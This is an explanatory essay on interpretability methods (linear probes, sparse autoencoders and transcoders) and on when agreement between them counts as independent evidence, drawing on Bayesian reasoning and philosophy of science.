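# Do Sparse Autoencoders, Linear Probes and Transcoders Independently Confirm One Another?

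## How the three methods work

Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and transcoders are methods for finding out which concepts a neural network represents internally. They belong to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work in terms people can understand. Researchers use each method to search the numbers a network computes while processing an input for patterns that match concepts people can name, such as "this sentence is in French". They often apply more than one method to the same network, and the results often seem to agree. How strong that agreement is as evidence depends on what each method does with the numbers.

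### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for every token. The activation is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, with 2,304 entries in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each layer reads a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, while the MLP, a small feedforward network, processes each token separately.

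If a model continues French sentences in French and German sentences in German, its activations must differ between the two. This difference is hard to find because the model learned it in training, and no list exists of the concepts it learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) points out that without such a list, it is difficult to tell whether a method has recovered anything meaningful.

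It is not even clear what should go on the list. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a concept, which they call a "feature": any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third definition but did not want to commit to it.

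Single neurons are the obvious place to look, and sometimes that works. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found neurons in the Pythia family of language models that fire almost only on French text. Fixing one such neuron at zero raised prediction error on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, so it does not exactly detect whether a sentence is in French. Many other neurons fire on several unrelated things.

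So researchers look for directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network encodes concepts as directions in activation space. If $f_1, \dots, f_m$ are the strengths of $m$ concepts in an input and $w_1, \dots, w_m$ are their directions, then the activation $x$ is approximately a weighted sum:

$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_m w_m$$

On this view, French text moves the activation some distance along a direction that represents French, whatever else the text is about. One reason to expect this, according to Elhage and colleagues, is that a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step, while a more complicated encoding would take several.

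The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that models represent all concepts linearly, and the weak version says that they represent some concepts this way. The strong version looks false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect counterexamples, including the days of the week, which two language models represent in a circle. Almost nothing could refute the weak version, so Lee and colleagues want every claim of linearity to name its model, layer, concept and dataset. An experiment could refute a claim like "French is linear in layer 12 of this model, on these sentences."

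In a space with 2,304 dimensions, at most 2,304 directions can be at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents many more concepts than that. In superposition, a model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal, so the concepts interfere with one another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this interference with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon. Suppose "French" and "legal text" are neighbours, 72° apart. A French contract activates both at strength 1, and projecting its activation onto the French direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the legal direction adds 0.31. Superposition works as long as few concepts are active at once.

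A bit of nonlinearity helps with the clean-up. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two concepts stored in one number. Let French add 1 and program code subtract 1, so that $h = f_{\text{French}} - f_{\text{code}}$. The ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, then recovers both: $\text{ReLU}(h)$ gives French and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ gives code, with an error only when both occur together. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, this recovers about 99% of the variance in each concept. A purely linear readout never gets above 50%. (A yes-or-no classifier would manage here too, since it can put its threshold at one half. The limit applies to recovering the concept's value.)

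One more distinction matters for everything that follows. The direction a network adds when text is French need not be the best direction for measuring whether text is French. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call these the representation vector and the probe vector. If $b$ is the probe vector for French, its reading of an activation is

$$b \cdot x = f_{\text{French}}\,(b \cdot w_{\text{French}}) + \sum_{j \neq \text{French}} f_j\,(b \cdot w_j)$$

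A good $b$ has a dot product near 1 with the French direction and near 0 with the direction of every other concept. If the French direction overlaps with the legal one, $b$ has to tilt away from the legal direction, which also tilts it away from the French one. Garg and colleagues also prove that if at most $k$ concepts are active at once, the number of dimensions needed to read them linearly must grow roughly with $k^2$, but only with the logarithm of the total number of concepts. A layer can therefore hold very many linearly readable concepts if only a few are active on each input.

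### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier for one concept that a researcher has named in advance. To build one for French, the researcher gathers sentences, labels each one $y = 1$ if it is in French and $y = 0$ if not, runs them through the network and records the activations. The network's own weights stay as they are. Logistic regression then fits a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

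$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

comes as close as possible to the labels. The quantity that training minimises is the cross-entropy, the average of $-y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$, which punishes confident mistakes most. A formula of this kind makes the log-odds of French a linear function of the activation. It is close to a textbook case: *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) introduces linear probing with the probability that a model's output language is French.

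Gurnee and colleagues did this with text from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. They averaged the activations over each sequence, trained one classifier per language and tested it on held-out sequences. They used activations from MLP neurons rather than the residual stream, and often limited the classifier to $k$ neurons, sometimes just one, which is how they found the French neuron.

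The result is a direction, $w$, and an accuracy, both of which depend heavily on the sentences used. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, a probe that merely detects people will do well. Similarly, if every negative example for a French probe were Chinese, a detector of the Latin alphabet would get a perfect score. Averaging over a sentence also makes a direction that responds only to French nouns look the same as one that responds to French in general.

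Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it. High probe accuracy shows that French has become linearly readable at some layer, but whichever sentences are used, it does not show that later layers use that information. To show that, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the output.

### Sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes no labels and no named concept. It takes a great many activations, and the aim is to rebuild each one from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version in two lines:

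$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first line is the encoder, which turns the activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ whose entries, called latents, are mostly zero. The second line is the decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of $x$. Each latent has an encoder direction, which is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The latent fires when the activation lines up strongly enough with its encoder direction, and the decoder then adds the latent's decoder direction to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it fired. These two directions correspond to the probe vector and representation vector of Garg and colleagues. Apart from the constant term, the decoder line is the same weighted sum as in the linear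 representation hypothesis, with latents in place of concepts.

Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in $z$, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active latents, small, but L0 is a count and has no useful gradient for training. They use the L1 penalty as a substitute, but it also shrinks every active latent toward zero, including those that should be large.

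Gao and colleagues removed the penalty by using TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the researcher chooses L0 directly. With $k = 32$ and a dictionary of 32,768 latents, fewer than one in a thousand are active on any token. Plain TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, regardless of how much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead applies the limit across a whole batch, so some tokens get many latents and others very few.

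The dictionaries can be huge. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. Without precautions, up to 90% of the latents in a large SAE stop firing altogether. Gao and colleagues reduced that to 7%.

The training objective doesn't measure whether an SAE's latents represent concepts. Researchers hope that a short description of an activation will also be meaningful, but Gao and colleagues note a case where it would not be. An SAE with unlimited latents, allowed to use only one at a time, could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly and be as sparse as possible without explaining anything.

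To get a result for French, someone has to search the finished dictionary for the right latent, and this search usually reintroduces labels. Gao and colleagues fit a small logistic regression to each latent separately and keep the latent that best predicts the label. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran the same sentences in ten languages through Gemma 2 2B and other models. For each latent, they took its mean activation on one language and subtracted its mean over the other nine. For most languages, this difference was far larger for one latent than for the rest.

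The result is a latent and the texts that activate it. Deng and colleagues' French latents also respond to context. A French noun activates them less when it follows the beginning of a Spanish sentence than when it stands alone. The researchers also removed the top two French decoder directions from the activations by subtracting each activation's projection onto them. This made the model much worse at predicting French but, for the most part, only slightly worse at predicting other languages. Spanish was a partial exception. In six layers, the second-ranked French latent was also one of the top two Spanish latents, which suggests that "French" is too narrow a name for it.

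The label "French" can also be too broad. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), French latents in earlier layers respond to word parts such as verb endings and affixes, while those in deeper layers respond more to function words, phrase boundaries and sentence structure. A researcher who reads a dozen example texts, all in French, could easily label any of these latents "French".

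### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is in an activation at one point. It leaves out what the network does next. A transcoder has nearly the same form as an SAE but a different target: it takes the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

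and train it to minimise

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Replacing $\text{MLP}(x)$ with $x$ in the transcoder's loss gives the SAE's loss. Dunefsky and colleagues say this training objective is the only difference between the two, but it changes what a latent is. A transcoder latent's encoder direction lies in the space of the MLP's inputs, and its decoder direction lies in the space of the MLP's outputs. A single latent therefore amounts to a small rule that adds the decoder direction to the predicted output when the input activates the latent.

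Dunefsky and colleagues could sometimes work out when a latent activates without running any text through the model. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, they compared one latent's encoder direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The best matches were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent evidently responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

Each transcoder latent adds its decoder direction to the MLP's output, which makes it possible to trace effects between layers. An earlier latent's direct contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. The activation changes with the text, but the dot product depends only on the two transcoders' weights. There is no such fixed number for SAEs on either side of an MLP, because the MLP's nonlinearity sits between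 them. The dot product describes the real network only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP well.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, combined the transcoder with TopK and added a linear term:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

A skip transcoder adds a matrix, $W_{\text{skip}}$, that handles the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. With 32 or 64 active latents, an ordinary transcoder can respond to its input along only 32 or 64 directions at a time, while a real MLP responds along many more. Adding $W_{\text{skip}}$ lowers the error, but whatever passes through it does not appear in any latent.

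For French, a transcoder might return a latent whose encoder direction detects French context and whose decoder direction makes French words more likely to come next. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, then fitted cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads at one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. For each latent, they measured how its activity was divided among the five languages. Latents in the middle layers were mostly active for several languages, while language-specific latents were concentrated near the beginning and the end. A small set of latents in the last layers picked up the identity of the language from early layers. The researchers could suppress one language and substitute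 another by intervening on these latents.

### Three results for one concept

Suppose a researcher has a result from each method for the same network. A probe separates French from other text with 99% accuracy. An SAE latent fires on French sentences and rarely on other text. A transcoder latent fires on the same sentences, and its output makes French words more likely.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about a concept on a six-step scale. The first and lowest claim is that some trace of the concept is present in the activation. The second is that a given kind of decoder can read it accurately, and the third is that a method has identified the network's own direction for it. The fourth is that a reconstruction can stand in for the original activation, the fifth is that intervening on the concept changes behaviour by the proposed route, and the sixth is that the account correctly predicts cases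 it was not fitted to. The probe's accuracy supports the first two claims. An SAE latent that fires on the same sentences might support the third, because the SAE was trained without the label "French". But the latent might only be a second reading of whatever the probe picked up, which could be French, the letter "é" or the habits of speakers in the European Parliament. The same doubt applies to the transcoder latent, at least until somebody intervenes on it, so it is unclear how much the second and third results add to the first.

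## What makes one method's confirmation of another independent

How much the SAE latent adds to the probe depends on what the SAE would have produced if the probe had been wrong. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a layer has a direction for French as such, and not merely for something that usually accompanies French. Let $A$ be a positive result from the probe and $B$ a positive result from the SAE. Then $B$ confirms $H$ independently of $A$ if

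$$P(B \mid A, \neg H) = P(B \mid \neg H)$$

In words: supposing that the hypothesis is false, the first positive result does not make the second more likely.

Two good methods will often agree because both are often right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they depend on each other. To judge whether they do, we need to measure how often they are wrong together.

Suppose the layer tracks accented letters rather than French, and only the French sentences in the researcher's labelled set have accents. A probe trained on those sentences will score well. If the researcher then uses the same sentences to search the SAE's dictionary, the best-scoring latent will probably be one for accented letters. The probe's success therefore makes the SAE's success very likely, even though the hypothesis is false. The methods' different inventors, code and training objectives do not prevent this.

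Such differences have some value. Separately written code protects against a bug in one program, and a second training run protects against an accident of the first run's random starting values. But each removes only one way for two results to be wrong together. For example, the accents can still skew the results when a new program is run on the old sentences.

Schupbach finds the existing formal definitions of independence unsatisfactory and proposes one based on explanation rather than probability. Harris (2025) examines the limits of this approach in *Robustness Reexamined*. The probabilistic definition has the advantage that one can calculate with it.

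### A worked example

Suppose a researcher's initial belief in $H$ is 0.3. Each method gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if $H$ is true and 0.3 if it is false. A positive result is then three times as probable if the hypothesis is true, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by this ratio:

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{result})}{P(\neg H \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid H)}{P(\text{result} \mid \neg H)}$$

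The initial odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. One positive result raises them to 1.29, which is a belief of 0.56.

If the two methods' errors are independent, their ratios multiply to 9, and belief rises to about 0.79. If their errors are identical, the first result determines the second, so the ratio stays at 3 and belief at 0.56.

Most real pairs of methods fall somewhere in between. Suppose that, if $H$ is false, there is a probability of 0.2 that a shared artifact makes both methods give a positive result. Each method's overall false-positive rate is still 0.3, so in the remaining cases each must go wrong by itself with probability 0.125, because $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 0.3$. The probability that both give a false positive is

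$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^2 = 0.2125$$

If $H$ is false, both methods give a positive result with probability 0.2125, compared with only 0.09 if their errors were independent. If $H$ is true and the methods miss it independently, both give a positive result with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore $0.81 / 0.2125$, or about 3.8.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief in $H$ |
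|---|---|---|
| One positive result | 3 | 0.56 |
| Two, with identical errors | 3 | 0.56 |
| Two, with a shared artifact (probability 0.2) | 3.8 | 0.62 |
| Two, with independent errors | 9 | 0.79 |

The second method raises belief by about 6 percentage points when the methods share an artifact and by 23 when they don't. Researchers couldn't tell which case they are in by testing each method separately, because each method has the same hit rate and false-positive rate in every row.

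More methods do not solve the problem if the artifact affects them too. However many there are, the probability that all of them give a positive result when $H$ is true cannot exceed 1, and when $H$ is false it cannot fall below 0.2. So

$$\frac{P(\text{all positive} \mid H)}{P(\text{all positive} \mid \neg H)} \leq \frac{1}{0.2} = 5$$

and belief can never rise above 0.68. In this example it doesn't even get that far. A third positive result lowers the ratio from 3.8 to 3.6, because a real effect would sometimes escape one of the three methods, while the artifact never does. Perfect agreement starts to look a little suspicious.

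A third method that is immune to the artifact, but otherwise no better than the first two, would raise the ratio to 11.4 and belief to 0.83. A direct check that excluded the artifact would raise belief further, from 0.62 to 0.97 without a third method, provided that the check always excludes the artifact when $H$ is true. The researcher in the French example could do most of this check by collecting some French sentences without accents.

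All these numbers are invented, and for real methods the probability of a shared artifact is usually unknown. The ceiling still shows roughly how small that probability has to be. A researcher who starts with a belief of 0.3 and wants to reach 0.95 by adding methods of this kind needs a likelihood ratio of about 44, which is possible only if the probability of the shared artifact is below 2.3%.

### Similar methods and different ones

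Psychologists faced this problem long before SAEs existed, since they can't look up a person's true honesty or intelligence either. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished reliability, which is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, from validity, which is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. They called independence "a matter of degree" and treated reliability and validity as regions of one continuum. Two training runs of the same SAE are near the reliability end. A probe and an SAE are closer to the validity end, but how much closer depends on what they share.

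Campbell and Fiske also proposed detecting a method's influence by measuring several traits with each of several methods and comparing all the correlations. One of their examples is a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates rated each child's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same two traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated with the test's measure of courtesy at only 0.13. Evidently, the two ratings correlated mostly because classmates had made both.

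Agreement between methods is also weak evidence if they agree just as well with measures of something else. Three subtests of "social intelligence", which used different kinds of task, correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31, but with tests of general mental alertness at between 0.29 and 0.48. There was therefore no sign that they measured anything separate from ordinary intelligence. To guard against this, Campbell and Fiske required a measure to agree more with other measures of the same trait than with measures of different traits. By the same standard, a French probe should agree clearly better with a French latent than with a Spanish one.

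This comparison works even when the methods are not fully independent. If two methods share a general bias, all the correlations between them go up, including those between different traits, and the researcher can still see whether the matching pairs stand out. Campbell and Fiske thought that this relative validity might be all that anyone could hope for in practice. The comparison can mislead, however, when a shared bias affects only one trait. If only the French sentences come from parliamentary debates, the French probe and the French latent can both pick up parliamentary style, while their Spanish counterparts do not. The French pair would then stand out because of style rather than language.

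### Twelve models with the same mistakes

*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving or measuring it. Robustness is appealing because if $m$ independent methods each fail with probability $p_0$, they all fail with probability only $p_0^m$. At a failure rate of 0.3, three methods would all be wrong less than 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the methods are independent, which was false in Wimsatt's own main example.

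The example concerns group selection, the idea that evolution acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Almost all the mathematical models of group selection predicted that it would matter only in very rare conditions. The biologist Wade then tested it in laboratory populations of flour beetles and found it strong enough to overwhelm individual selection working in the opposite direction. He went back to the models, of which there were twelve, and found that their simplifying assumptions were mostly different but that five kept recurring. Every model made at least three of the five, and five models made all of them. All five assumptions were biologically wrong, and each on its own made group selection look weaker than it is. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, which leaves out the larger of the two effects.

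The modellers reached the same conclusion even though some were sympathetic to group selection and others were sceptical. Wimsatt attributes this to shared habits of simplification, particularly that of treating a group as a mere collection of individuals. Such shortcuts save a lot of work but fail in systematic ways, so people who use the same shortcut tend to make the same mistake. Several shortcuts together can also hide one another's biases. Wimsatt calls the result illusory robustness and warns that good investigators can overlook it for a long time.

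A thirteenth model built in the same way would presumably have given the same result as the other twelve. The beetle evidence could contradict the models because it did not depend on the modellers' assumptions.

### The argument from coincidence

Agreement between methods is sometimes convincing. The best-known example is in *Microscopes*, a chapter of the philosopher Hacking's 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. Under an electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dark dots called dense bodies, which might have been artifacts of that microscope. To check, researchers mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, took electron micrographs, and then stained the same specimens and examined them under a fluorescence microscope. The letters let them compare the same part of the same cell, and the dots were in exactly the same places under both microscopes.

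Hacking calls electron transmission and fluorescence "essentially unrelated chunks of physics" and says it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same arrangement of dots by accident. Richard Skaer, his mentor in the laboratory, had expected to prove that the dots were artifacts, but gave up the idea within five minutes of looking at the finished pictures.

In terms of the definition above, Hacking argues that $P(B \mid A, \neg H)$ is tiny because the processes differ and the result is very specific. A particular pattern of dots in a particular square is much harder to match by luck than the mere presence of dots. Interpretability results vary a lot in how specific they are. Two methods match only weakly if both found something for French, and much more strongly if they respond to the same hundred tokens in a long text, with the same exceptions.

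Hacking also limits his conclusion to the claim that the dots are not an artifact of the electron microscope. He says explicitly that one can accept this without knowing what dense bodies are, and that microscopes alone will never settle what they are. A second microscope also would not help identify damage already in the slice as damage, since both instruments would show it faithfully.

Deciding whether two methods differ in the way that matters takes some knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* accepts Hacking's argument but points out that "different" may depend on theory, since we need a theory of light and of the microscope to know that these instruments work differently. Hacking gives theory a smaller role. He mentions the field emission microscope, whose pictures of molecules people first explained as shadows and later as diffraction patterns, without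 ever losing confidence in the pictures. His point is fair for trust in one instrument, but to claim that two instruments have unrelated errors, we still need some idea of what could go wrong in each.

Methods that share a flaw can agree on a false result, as happened with the bacterial mesosome. In the 1950s, electron microscopists began to see folded, bag-like membranes in certain bacteria, and for about 15 years they treated images of specimens prepared in various ways as evidence that these structures existed. By the late 1970s, they had concluded that mesosomes were artifacts of the chemical treatment used to preserve the cells. Many of the preparations shared a damaging step. Scholars disagree about the lesson. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that agreement between techniques had failed as a test of what is real. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, used the same episode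 to defend that test. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, checked Culp's principles against the history and found that the microbiologists had instead argued about which preparation processes were reliable. On any of these readings, the number of agreeing preparations was a poor guide until people had asked what each one did to the cell.

### When a second result from the same source helps

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) proved that there are exceptions to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, the idea that a more independent source is always better.

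Bovens and Hartmann compare two positive reports from one instrument with one positive report from each of two separate instruments. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability $r$, or useless. A useless instrument gives a positive report with probability $a$, whatever the facts are. They start with a belief of 0.5 in the hypothesis and set both $r$ and $a$ to 0.2. The instruments test a consequence of the hypothesis, which holds with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Two positive reports from one instrument then raise belief to 0.80, but one from each of two instruments raises it only to 0.77.

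The reason is that an instrument reporting at random would rarely come up positive twice. The repeat is a test of the instrument, and passing it makes both reports more credible. For a single consequence, two instruments do better only if

$$(1-a)(1-r) < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and here the left-hand side is 0.64. In other words, repetition wins when the researcher begins with little trust in the instrument and when a useless one would seldom give a positive report.

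Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that bad scientific instruments seldom give random results. Suppose an economist takes a correlation between unemployment benefits and unemployment as evidence that one causes the other, when a third factor drives both. Computing the correlation again on the same data will give the same number, whereas a useless source in Bovens and Hartmann's model answers at random, so a repeat might give a different answer and expose it.

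So Claveau changes one assumption and gives the unreliable source a fixed bias, either always towards a positive report or always towards a negative one. A second report from the same source then adds nothing. With Bovens and Hartmann's numbers, belief after two reports from one instrument is 0.65 instead of 0.80, the same as after the first report. Two separate instruments still give 0.77, and in this version of the model they always do better than one.

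In 2011, while Claveau was writing, the OPERA collaboration measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Most physicists suspected an unknown fault in the experiment. Repeating it unchanged would not have reassured them, because the fault would still have been there. Another collaboration, ICARUS, used the same beam of neutrinos from CERN but a different detector, so its result was independent of any fault in OPERA's detector, though not of a fault in the beam. The official explanation for OPERA's result was a defect in its detector, which would not have affected ICARUS.

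Both random errors and biases occur in interpretability. Fitting the same logistic regression twice to the same activations and labels gives the same direction, so the second fit adds no evidence. SAE training starts from random values, so a second run can expose a latent that was just an accident of the first. But if the latent is a product of the training text, the second run will tend to produce it again. Repeating a run with new seeds therefore tests for the random errors in Bovens and Hartmann's model, but not for Claveau's biases.

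Sources can also be only partly independent, as with ICARUS. When Claveau lets the degree of independence vary, more independence occasionally lowers belief, but only if the researcher's initial trust in each source is below 0.18, and in only about 2% of the possible combinations of settings. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (Osimani and Landes, 2023) presents a model with both random error and bias, where long runs of consistent reports can also arouse suspicion. There are again exceptions to the thesis, but over a considerably smaller area of the parameter space than in the two earlier models. Looking for a source with different biases is therefore a good rule of thumb.

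### Consistency and recovery

Several methods can be consistent with one another without any of them recovering the truth. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that applies causal inference to interpretability, explain this with the idea of an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, so the three tests agree but all miss the magnetisation, which takes a magnet to detect.

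Something similar can happen to an autoencoder. Let $E$ be its encoder, $D$ its decoder and $M$ any invertible transformation of the latents. Then

$$D(E(x)) = (D \circ M)\big((M^{-1} \circ E)(x)\big)$$

so an autoencoder with encoder $M^{-1} \circ E$ and decoder $D \circ M$ reconstructs every activation exactly as well as the original. Suppose one version has a latent for French and a latent for legal text. Another might have one latent for their sum and one for their difference. Reconstruction error alone gives no reason to prefer the first version.

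Sparsity does favor the first version, since a French love letter would need only one latent there and two in the second. Joshi and colleagues accept that sparsity is a useful preference but deny that it guarantees the right answer, because several different sparse dictionaries can score about equally well. For them, a method has recovered a set of concepts only if each latent corresponds to one concept, regardless of the latents' order and scale. That requires, among other things, data in which the concepts vary separately. If every French text in the collection were a contract, an SAE could become sparser by merging French and legal text into a single latent. A French probe trained on the same texts could not separate the two either, so the methods would then agree on the wrong concept.

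Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, reach a similar conclusion about methods for explaining the outputs of neural networks. They regard agreement between methods as a good sign but warn that all the methods may give the same wrong explanation. So they first require each method to give consistent explanations in related cases. This excludes erratic methods, but not a method that is wrong in the same way every time. Researchers can measure a method's consistency on any network, but they can measure how well it recovers a network's concepts only if they already know those concepts.

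Disagreement is not conclusive either. Two methods that aim at the same quantity and give different answers cannot both be right, but a probe and an SAE decoder may aim at different quantities. The best direction for detecting French need not be the direction the network adds to represent it, so the two methods could give different directions and both be correct.

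## What it means for a probe and a latent to agree

A probe and an SAE can return different directions for French and both be right, so a researcher has to decide what counts as agreement. Four natural checks are whether both classify the same examples correctly, whether both activate on the same inputs, whether their directions are close, and whether intervening on either one changes the model's output in the same way. These checks can give different results for the same pair.

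### How to measure each kind

For classification, the usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. We can also compute an AUC for a single latent by using its activation as the score.

Shared mistakes are more informative than shared successes here too. Suppose a probe and a latent each misclassify 50 of 1,000 sentences. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share only two or three of them, so if they share 40, they are probably responding to the same thing. (Or the 40 sentences have the wrong labels, which is worth checking.)

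To measure whether two latents activate on the same inputs, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, use

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t u_t\, v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}}$$

where $u_t$ and $v_t$ are the activations of the two latents on token $t$. The result is 1 if the two activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together. The formula also works for a probe if one first replaces its negative scores with zero. It does not subtract averages, so latents that are active often will overlap even if they have nothing to do with each other. If each is active on a random quarter of all tokens, always at the same strength, $\rho$ is already 0.25.

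For directions, the measure is the cosine of the angle between them. Most earlier work identifies a latent with its decoder direction alone, as Liu and Deng (2026) note in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*

For effects on the output, let $F$ be the part of the network that comes after the layer in question, and let $h_j(x)$ be the activation of latent $j$ and $d_j$ its decoder direction. Removing the latent's contribution from an activation $x$ changes the output by

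$$e_j(x) = F\big(x - h_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F(x)$$

Suvorikova and colleagues compare $e_j$ with $e_k$ the same way they compare activations. The result is 1 if the two removals always push the output in the same direction, in constant proportion, and −1 if they push it in opposite directions. A probe has no decoder direction, so the researcher must also decide what to subtract.

### One kind of agreement without another

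French paragraphs usually contain both the word "le" and some accented letters. A latent for "le" and a latent for accents would each identify French paragraphs almost perfectly, but they would hardly ever activate on the same token.

Two probes for the same concept can both classify well without having similar directions. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), researchers trained probes on pairs of image categories that represented the same visual concept, such as the presence of an object, and expected the two probes in each pair to have similar weights. In one model, InternVL3.5, the cosines for presence and spatial position were much lower than expected, although the probes performed well. The matching pairs still had higher cosines than the others, so the probes agreed in the relative sense that Campbell and Fiske accepted.

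Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the similarity of two latents' decoder directions doesn't limit how similar their activations can be, even when the latents reconstruct every model activation exactly. Suppose one latent activates when French is weakly present and another when it is strongly present, and both add the French direction. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. If French and formal speech instead always occur together at the same strength but have perpendicular directions, and each has its own latent, the two latents have a decoder cosine of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

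Less extreme cases are probably common. One SAE might have a single French latent, while another has one latent for French nouns and one for all other French words. If all three latents add the same direction and the two narrower ones account for equal shares of the squared activation, the broad latent has an activation similarity of $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71, with each of them. With four equal parts, the similarity would be 0.5, even though neither SAE is faulty.

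Effects on the output depend on both the activations and the directions. If the rest of the network is linear, Suvorikova and colleagues show that

$$\text{output similarity} = \rho \times \cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k)$$

where the matrix $J$ describes what the later layers do to a direction. Two latents that are rarely active together therefore can't have similar effects overall. But high activation similarity and close directions are not enough, because $J$ can change the angle. Take the directions $(1,\ 0.1)$ and $(1,\ -0.1)$, whose cosine is 0.98. If the later layers ignore the first entry, removing one has exactly the opposite effect to removing the other. Real networks are not linear, so the formula holds only approximately, for small changes.

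Suvorikova and colleagues also compared real SAEs. They trained five with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model of children's stories. Each SAE had 64 latents, with 16 active on any token. Using a similarity of 0.7 as the threshold, about 1% of latents matched by decoder cosine. By activation, 29% matched on stories about families and 31% on stories about animals. Some of the gap between decoder and activation matches comes from the activation measure itself, since a quarter of the latents are active on any token. The difference between topics is small, but decoder cosines could not have shown it because they do not depend on the text.

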